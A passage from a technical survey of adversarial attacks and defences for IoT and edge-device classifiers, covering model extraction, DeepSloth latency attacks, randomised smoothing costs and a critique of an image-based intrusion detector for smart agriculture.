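Copying the CIFAR-10 model with 50,000 queries would take between half an hour and 3.4 hours on three commercial boards, based on the average time of 1,000 measured queries. The attacker has to do this only once, and can then compute adversarial examples for every device with the same model. In the test, however, the attacker had the target's training pictures, though without their labels. A real attacker would have to collect similar pictures.

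The attack worked much less well on a model that detects people, where accuracy fell only from 86.1% to 73.4% with FGSM and 75.7% with PGD. The researchers suggest that a boundary between two classes is harder to cross. The copy was probably also worse. It agreed with its target 82% of the time, but guessing gives about 50% agreement with two classes and 10% with ten.

### What quantisation does to defences

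Costa and Pinto also tested six defences. Four change the training, which takes place at full precision before quantisation.

- **PGD adversarial training** consistently increased the change needed to fool the models, and this held after quantisation.
- **Sinkhorn adversarial training**, a variant that also reduces the distance between the model's representations of clean and altered pictures, did slightly better on this measure.
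- **Ensemble adversarial training** uses adversarial examples from other models and is meant to prevent transfer. It did not. Under the transferred Carlini-Wagner attack, the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model scored 4.0%, slightly less than without a defence.
- **Defensive distillation** trains a second model on the first one's output probabilities. Against Square's L2 version, it left the 8-bit model with 80% accuracy but the full-precision model with only 50%, so rounding probably did much of the work.

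The other two defences process the picture before it reaches the model. Feature squeezing, which did badly on charging records, smooths the picture and reduces the number of colour levels. Pixel Defend uses a second neural network to reconstruct a clean version. Feature squeezing gave better results against almost every attack. It left the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model with 71.4% accuracy under the transferred Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 18.0% for PGD adversarial training.

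That comparison is unfair to adversarial training. The researchers computed new attacks against each retrained model, but tested the input filters only on adversarial examples made for the undefended models. They explain that filters can mask gradients and create a false sense of security, which is why the filters should have faced an adaptive attack. Even against those examples, feature squeezing failed on the coffee pictures, with 15.2% accuracy under the same Carlini-Wagner attack.

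The results for detecting people are also doubtful. With feature squeezing, the 8-bit model's accuracy without an attack rose from 91.0% to 96.6%. Blurring a picture should not help that much, so the two figures may come from different test pictures.

### Attacks on delay and battery life

A multi-exit model can also save computation. It has additional classifiers between its layers and stops at the first one that is confident enough, so an easy picture needs only the first few layers. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack called DeepSloth that removes this saving in computation.

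Ordinary adversarial examples don't slow such a model down. They make it confident of a wrong answer, so it may stop even earlier. DeepSloth instead uses PGD to minimise

Σᵢ J(Fᵢ(x + v), u)

where v is the change to the picture, Fᵢ is the output of exit i, and u gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, the attack pushes each exit towards 10% for every class, so none is confident enough to stop.

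Hong and colleagues measure the saving as "efficacy", which is close to 1 if most inputs leave at the first exits and 0 if none leave early. The table gives results for a model with 14 exits on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Efficacy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 88% |
| DeepSloth | 0.01 | 13% |
| DeepSloth, adjusted to preserve accuracy | 0.02 | 81% |
| DeepSloth, transferred from a model for a different dataset | 0.63 | 83% |

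The standard attack would be easy to notice because the model also gets most answers wrong. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also notes that this attack does not preserve predictions. The adjusted version is harder to detect, since an accuracy of 81% might look like the result of a slightly worse camera while the device does nearly all the computation that early exits should have saved.

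The consequences are worse when a device runs only the first part of the model and sends uncertain inputs to a cloud server for the rest. In the researchers' example, the device normally sent 5% of CIFAR-10 pictures to the cloud. Each round trip took about 11 milliseconds, so the average network delay was 0.5 milliseconds. Under attack, the device sent 96%, and the average rose to almost 11 milliseconds. On a harder dataset, the device sent 67% of pictures even without an attack, so the average rose only from 7.4 to 11 milliseconds.

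According to the abstract, the attack multiplies the delay by 1.5 to 5, but in the first case the delay increases about 20 times. The abstract's range seems to come from dividing the added delay by the 2 milliseconds the attacker needs to compute each change on a powerful graphics processor.

A delay of eleven milliseconds would hardly matter to a person waiting for an answer, but the researchers assumed a fast connection to a nearby data centre. At 1,000 bits per second, a 3,072-byte CIFAR-10 picture would take about 25 seconds to send. A battery-powered device on such a link would also have to transmit 19 times as often.

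Adversarial training gave limited protection. Training on PGD examples raised efficacy under DeepSloth from 0.01 to 0.33 but lowered accuracy without an attack from 89% to 72%. Training on DeepSloth examples raised efficacy to 0.44, but this model was no longer robust to PGD.

Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose inputs bypass the early exits unusually often. A device could also limit how many inputs it sends per hour and use its own prediction for the rest. This would save battery power, but during an attack the device would have to act on low-confidence predictions.

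*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* covers later attacks, including one designed to drain the battery and memory of IoT devices and one that poisons training so that the finished model rarely stops early.

### When a defence has to be paid for

Defences also use time, energy and memory, and it matters who pays and when. The table gives rough estimates for typical versions.

| Defence | Before deployment | For each input | Extra storage |
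|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ten PGD steps | about 11 times ordinary training | nothing | nothing |
| Feature squeezing | choosing the settings | a filter, plus a second run if the device compares the outputs | almost nothing |
| Pixel Defend | training the second network | running the second network | more than 2 million parameters |
| Ensemble of five models | five times ordinary training | five runs | four more models |
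| Randomised smoothing | training on noisy data | from about 20 to 100,000 runs | nothing |

Adversarial training suits microcontrollers because the manufacturer does it once, on a large computer, and the finished model is no bigger or slower. (In federated learning, the devices do the training themselves.) In Costa and Pinto's tests, though, PGD adversarial training lowered the 8-bit models' accuracy on unattacked inputs from 87.5% to 81.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.0% to 78.5% for detecting people, but only from 97.0% to 96.0% on the coffee pictures.

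An input filter or detector has to run on every input, although nearly all are harmless. If a model takes 50 milliseconds and the device runs it again on a simplified copy of the input, each decision takes at least 100 milliseconds and about twice the energy. Costa and Pinto consider feature squeezing feasible on microcontrollers with hardware for signal processing or floating-point arithmetic. PixelDefend is too large, because even at one byte per parameter its network would nearly fill the program storage of the largest class 4 device. Small trained detectors need less computation, but the energy figures for those tested on charging and clean-room data are too unclear to estimate battery life.

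A device that uses an ensemble has to store all its models. Five models of 100 KiB each would fill the program storage of a small class 3 device. Running them one after another keeps working memory use low but takes five times as long as running one. DODEM runs only one of its two prediction models on each input, which saves time but not storage, and it also has to run a detector.

### The price of a guarantee

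Unlike these defences, randomised smoothing guarantees that an attack within a given budget will fail. It works with any classifier, including a quantised one, because it needs only the classifier's predictions for many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

If the classifier gives the most common answer with a probability of at least p, and p is above 50%, no change smaller than the certified radius

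R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. R is an L2 distance, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.32. A small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot turn a large majority into a minority.

The device can't compute p exactly, so it has to estimate a safe lower limit from a finite number of runs. The table shows the largest radius the device can certify when every copy gets the same answer, σ is 0.25, and the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1%. Each run takes 50 milliseconds.

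| Runs | Time | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 second | 0.14 |
| 100 | 5 seconds | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 50 seconds | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 8 minutes | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 83 minutes | 0.95 |

A certificate based on 100,000 runs therefore takes 5,000 seconds for one input. If the processor draws 0.05 watts, it uses 250 joules per input, and certifying 40 inputs would drain a battery that stores 10,000 joules. Cherappa and colleagues rate the feasibility of randomised smoothing on edge devices as "medium", which seems reasonable only for a small number of runs or for a gateway with much more computing power.

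Even the largest radius in the table may be too small. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, the maximum allowed in the test on circuit boards, moves the picture an L2 distance of 1.74. More noise would increase the radius but make the pictures harder to recognise. The certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too.

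The full calculation is more useful before deployment. A manufacturer can run it on a large computer for a few hundred test inputs and measure the share that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a sufficient radius. The device can then use fewer noisy copies, as the radio receiver did. The manufacturer's result describes the model's average performance but doesn't certify any particular reading that the device later receives.

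## One defence for traffic records and images

A gateway that handles several types of data may need a separate defence for each, and each defence takes up storage and computing time. In *Image-Based Dual Defense Strategy for Adversarially Robust IDS in Smart Agriculture*, Saadouni, Gherbi and colleagues try to avoid this for a farm network that carries both ordinary traffic and photographs of crops. They turn the traffic into images so that one intrusion detector with one defence can process both.

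### From 138 records to one picture

The traffic comes from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CIC IoT dataset 2023* (2023), also known as CICIoT2023. The institute carried out 33 attacks on a network of 105 devices and sorted the attacks into seven categories, such as spoofing and brute-force password guessing. Benign traffic forms an eighth class. Each record has 46 features.

Saadouni and colleagues convert traffic records into colour pictures; photographs need no conversion. They first rescale every feature to the range of a pixel, 0 to 255, using quantile normalisation, which is based on each value's rank among all values, so that a few extreme values don't distort the picture. They then rearrange 138 consecutive records of 46 values each, 6,348 values in total, into a picture of 46 by 46 pixels with three values per pixel.

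*A Transfer Learning and Optimized CNN Based Intrusion Detection System* (2022) used a similar conversion for network traffic in vehicles, and its images show why the idea can work. A denial-of-service attack sent empty messages in rapid succession, which produced solid black patterns. Another attack produced patterns more random than those of normal traffic.

The farm detector passes each picture to VGG16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. Without its final layers, VGG16 outputs a long list of features instead of naming an object. A search algorithm modelled on flying geese selects the most useful features, and a random forest uses them to classify the picture. Saadouni and colleagues chose a forest because training it on ready-made features takes far less time and computation than training a deep network.

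Grouping records has two drawbacks. The detector gives one label to 138 records, but on a working gateway these may come from several devices, only one of them infected. It also has to wait for enough records to fill an image, which takes 2 hours and 18 minutes if a quiet farm network produces one record a minute.

Some pictures may also share records. The brute-force class comes from just one of the 33 attacks, yet it has 2,550 pictures, which would require about 352,000 records if none were shared. Saadouni and colleagues don't state whether pictures share records. If they do, the test pictures may contain records that the forest was trained on.

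### Denoising and retraining

The defence has two parts. One is a denoising autoencoder, which tries to restore a picture before VGG16 receives it. The encoder E compresses the picture x and the decoder D rebuilds it, and training minimises the average of

‖x − D(E(x))‖²

over clean pictures only. The autoencoder should therefore learn what clean pictures look like and leave out anything else, whichever attack produced it. The encoder has three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 128 filters, and each layer's output shrinks to half its width and height. The decoder reverses these steps.

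The other part of the defence is a limited form of adversarial training. Saadouni and colleagues made one altered version of each picture for each attack and retrained the forest on the clean and altered pictures together. They didn't retrain VGG16, so its features remain as easy to disturb as before. In the combined defence, every picture passes through the autoencoder and VGG16, and the retrained forest then classifies it.

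They used FGSM, its variant FGM, and PGD. The table shows accuracy on the eight traffic classes. Accuracy was 99.41% without an attack or a defence.

| Attack and budget | No defence | Retrained forest | Autoencoder | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.01 | 98.99% | 98.78% | 99.85% | 99.46% |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 40.00% | 97.46% | 98.35% | 99.45% |
| FGSM, 0.3 | 17.55% | 97.38% | 48.69% | 99.56% |
| FGM, 0.3 | 26.28% | 95.64% | 50.46% | 96.50% |
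| PGD, 0.1 | 47.00% | 96.84% | 99.48% | 99.61% |
| PGD, 0.3 | 50.69% | 97.01% | 99.54% | 99.62% |

With both the autoencoder and the retrained forest, accuracy was at least 99.46% at a perturbation budget of 0.01 and at least 96.50% at 0.3. The result at 0.01 is weak evidence for the defence, because the undefended detector's accuracy also stayed above 98.7% under all three attacks. At 0.3 the defence improved accuracy greatly, mostly because of the retrained forest. The autoencoder alone failed against FGSM and FGM, and with it the detector recognised no pictures of reconnaissance, the category that includes port scans. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that the autoencoder removes perturbations well regardless of their size.

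The combined defence also did worse on some classes than the averages suggest. Under FGM at 0.3, it recognised 86.3% of brute-force pictures and 90.6% of benign ones. In normal use, the false-alarm rate matters more. With the autoencoder alone and no attack, the detector mislabelled 1.5% to 2.2% of benign pictures. At that rate, a gateway that completed one picture a minute would raise 22 to 31 false alarms a day. Saadouni and colleagues write that the combined defence doesn't reduce accuracy on clean traffic, but they give no figures for this.

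### Pixels that no traffic could produce

FGSM changes nearly every pixel. A photograph altered this way is still a possible image, but each pixel in a traffic picture stands for a measurement, and the altered values must still describe possible traffic. In the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's summary of the data, the features "IPv" and "LLC" have the same mean and standard deviation to the last digit, so they probably always have the same value, but FGSM can raise one and lower the other.

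*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that up to 80.3% of adversarial examples for IoT traffic broke such rules. Counting these examples makes detectors look more vulnerable than they are. The share may well be higher here, because an altered image is valid only if all 138 of its records are valid, and the attacker may not have sent all of them.

Quantile normalisation also affects how much a small change in a pixel changes the feature value it represents. If it spreads the ranks evenly, as Saadouni and colleagues describe, a pixel of medium brightness represents the median, which is about 16 for the feature "Rate". On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an increase of 0.25 from the middle takes the rate from 16 to 117, the 75th percentile, and another increase of 0.25 takes it to the maximum of 8,388,608.

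Some of the autoencoder's success may come from removing changes that only an attacker with access to the finished picture could make. The autoencoder takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, the size VGG16 requires here, so the software enlarges the original 46 by 46 pictures. Each traffic value then covers about 24 pixels, which should be equal or blend smoothly into their neighbours. An attack computed on the enlarged picture can change each pixel separately, and any network that smooths the picture will undo much of this. An attacker who sends different traffic changes the value itself, so all 24 pixels change together and smoothing doesn't help.

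Such an attacker would also try to make records look normal, like the padded floods that a random forest failed to detect in the AdIoTack tests. An autoencoder trained to reproduce normal traffic would probably leave these records unchanged. The unrealistic attacks may therefore be easier to remove than the traffic a real attacker would send, which would make the test too lenient in this respect, even if it is too strict in others.

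### Attacks on only part of the detector

Saadouni and colleagues call their attacks white-box but computed them on VGG16 alone, mainly because the forest has no gradient to follow. They also expected corrupted features to mislead the forest indirectly, and they were right about the undefended detector, whose accuracy under FGSM was 17.55%.

The test of the defence used the same kind of altered pictures, computed without the autoencoder or the retrained forest, so it included no adaptive attack. An attacker could adapt by running PGD through the autoencoder and VGG16 together, as with the denoiser for radio signals. For the forest, the attacker could train a smooth substitute or use HopSkipJump, which needs only the final label. Saadouni and colleagues cite an earlier detector, RADIANT, whose developers tested it against HopSkipJump.

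Several results suggest that even the attacks on VGG16 were weak. PGD normally does at least as much damage as FGSM with the same budget, but at 0.3 the undefended detector had 50.69% accuracy under PGD and 17.55% under FGSM. PGD also did slightly less damage at 0.3 than at 0.1. Its steps may have been too short or too few to use the whole budget, or its changes may have fitted VGG16 so closely that they transferred badly to the forest. Saadouni and colleagues also don't explain which loss the attacks used. FGSM and PGD increase the loss for a correct label, but VGG16 outputs no labels once its final layers are removed.

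With the combined defence, FGSM did no more harm at a budget of 0.3 than at 0.01, although the larger budget allowed changes thirty times as large. The forest may have learned to recognise the attack. FGSM calculates its change from the correct label, so pictures of one class may all receive similar changes. A forest trained on these pictures can use the change as a clue to the class. The clue becomes clearer as the budget grows, but it disappears when the attacker uses a different method.

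### A photograph or a traffic picture

For the second type of data, Saadouni and colleagues used 2,560 photographs from a public collection of 139 kinds of crop. They put all the photographs into a single class, "normal crop", added it to the eight traffic classes and repeated the attacks with a budget of 0.3. They report an accuracy of at least 96.71% as evidence that the defence works in real agricultural settings.

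That figure is the average over all nine classes. The crop class scored 100% under every attack, and the eight traffic classes averaged 96.30% in the worst case. Traffic accuracy under FGSM was about three points lower than in the earlier test without photographs. Adding the ninth class may have made the task harder, or results may vary this much between training runs.

The perfect score for crops isn't surprising, because the detector only has to tell a photograph of a plant from a grid of traffic values. It doesn't have to name the plant, find a disease or notice that somebody has tampered with the photograph. The software already distinguishes the two kinds of input, since it converts only the traffic records into grids.

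Without a defence, accuracy over the nine classes fell to 11.47% under FGSM, with an F1 score of 2.97%. A detector that gave every picture the same label would do about as badly. Saadouni and colleagues don't break this result down by class, so it's unclear whether the photographs needed protection. If the detector labelled every picture "normal crop", it classified all the photographs correctly without a defence.

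An attacker who tampers with a farm camera would want to hide a diseased leaf or a fire. Saadouni and colleagues suggest that their system could supply cleaner images during wildfires, but they tested neither the quality of the restored photographs nor any program that uses them. Each photograph in their collection is labelled with its crop, so they could have run a more useful experiment by attacking a crop classifier and measuring how often the autoencoder restored the correct label.

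### Running it on the farm

Saadouni and colleagues want to run the detector on a local computer rather than in the cloud, to avoid delays and send less data over the farm's connection. They report 22 to 42 milliseconds per picture and conclude that moderate hardware is enough. But they ran their experiments on a workstation with 128 GB of memory, after a cloud service's 29 GB proved too little. Training and computing the attacks probably needed most of that, so the 128 GB figure doesn't show how much the finished detector needs.

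Without its final layers, VGG16 has about 14.7 million parameters, which take up roughly 56 MiB at four bytes each. That is several times the program storage of a typical class 10 router, though a Raspberry Pi could hold it easily. The autoencoder, as described, adds only about 334,000 parameters. Selecting features saves almost nothing at this stage, because VGG16 still has to compute all of them first. Selection and the forest together took less than 0.1 milliseconds.

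Speed may not be a problem. If a small gateway took 50 times as long as the workstation, it would need about two seconds per picture and could still process 65 records a second. But nobody has measured the speed on such a gateway, or the energy use on one that runs on solar power or a battery.

### Filtering traffic and calling it adversarial

Bommana, Veeramachaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks in IoT Using Deep Learning AI Models*, also clean the input before classifying it. According to Saadouni and colleagues, the method applies three filters to remove high-frequency noise and irrelevant detail, then extracts features with a modified convolutional network. Two more networks together classify the input as normal or adversarial. The output doesn't name the type of attack, so an operator would still have to identify it.

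Bommana and colleagues report an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.95 on a dataset of IoT and industrial traffic and 0.97 on another, RT-IoT2022. The curve plots the share of attacks detected against the rate of false alarms. The area under it equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial record higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

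The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *RT-IoT2022* (2024) uses "adversarial" for ordinary network attacks, such as floods, port scans and password guessing, and lists no attacks that use computed changes to fool a model. According to Saadouni and colleagues, Bommana's evaluation involved no specific adversarial attack either. The 0.97 therefore seems to measure how well the system detects ordinary intrusions, and provides no evidence that the system would withstand an evasion attack.

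A score of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, even as a measure of intrusion detection. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists 110,610 attack records, of which 94,659 are one kind of flood. If the test data had the same proportions, a detector that ranked every flood above all normal traffic and guessed on the other attacks would score about 0.93.

### Other claims across data types

Nassiri, Khyat and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Machine Learning for Cybersecurity in Internet of Things Environments*, reviewed about 60 studies of detectors that combine several types of data. They list evasion among the main threats to IoT systems, but their comparison of ten designs gives only accuracy, F1 scores and AUC on the original datasets, with no results under adversarial attack. Even an F1 score of 0.99 on those datasets does not measure robustness. For some designs, the comparison gives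 results only on traffic datasets, including CICIoT2023, so it is doubtful whether they handle different types of data.

Negative results are just as hard to generalise. Chathoth and Lee found their three defences largely ineffective on three datasets, but all three datasets contain motion data. Feature squeezing allows a better comparison because it has been tested on different types of data. It worked better on CIFAR-10 pictures than on charging records, although those results come from different studies with different attacks. A charging record contains little detail that can be removed without losing useful information, whereas 138 traffic records of the same attack repeat much of the same information. This repetition may be why the autoencoder did no harm to clean traffic.

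Defences against poisoning have been more successful. FLAME and FLTrust each worked on more than one type of data. Both compare model updates, which are long lists of parameters whatever the devices measure, so neither has to define a small change to a photograph or a possible change to a traffic record. A defence against evasion has to define these changes because the attacker alters the data directly. Saadouni and colleagues gave both types of data the same format and the same perturbation budget of 0.3, although an attacker can change any pixel of a stolen photograph but can't send a fraction of a Telnet connection.
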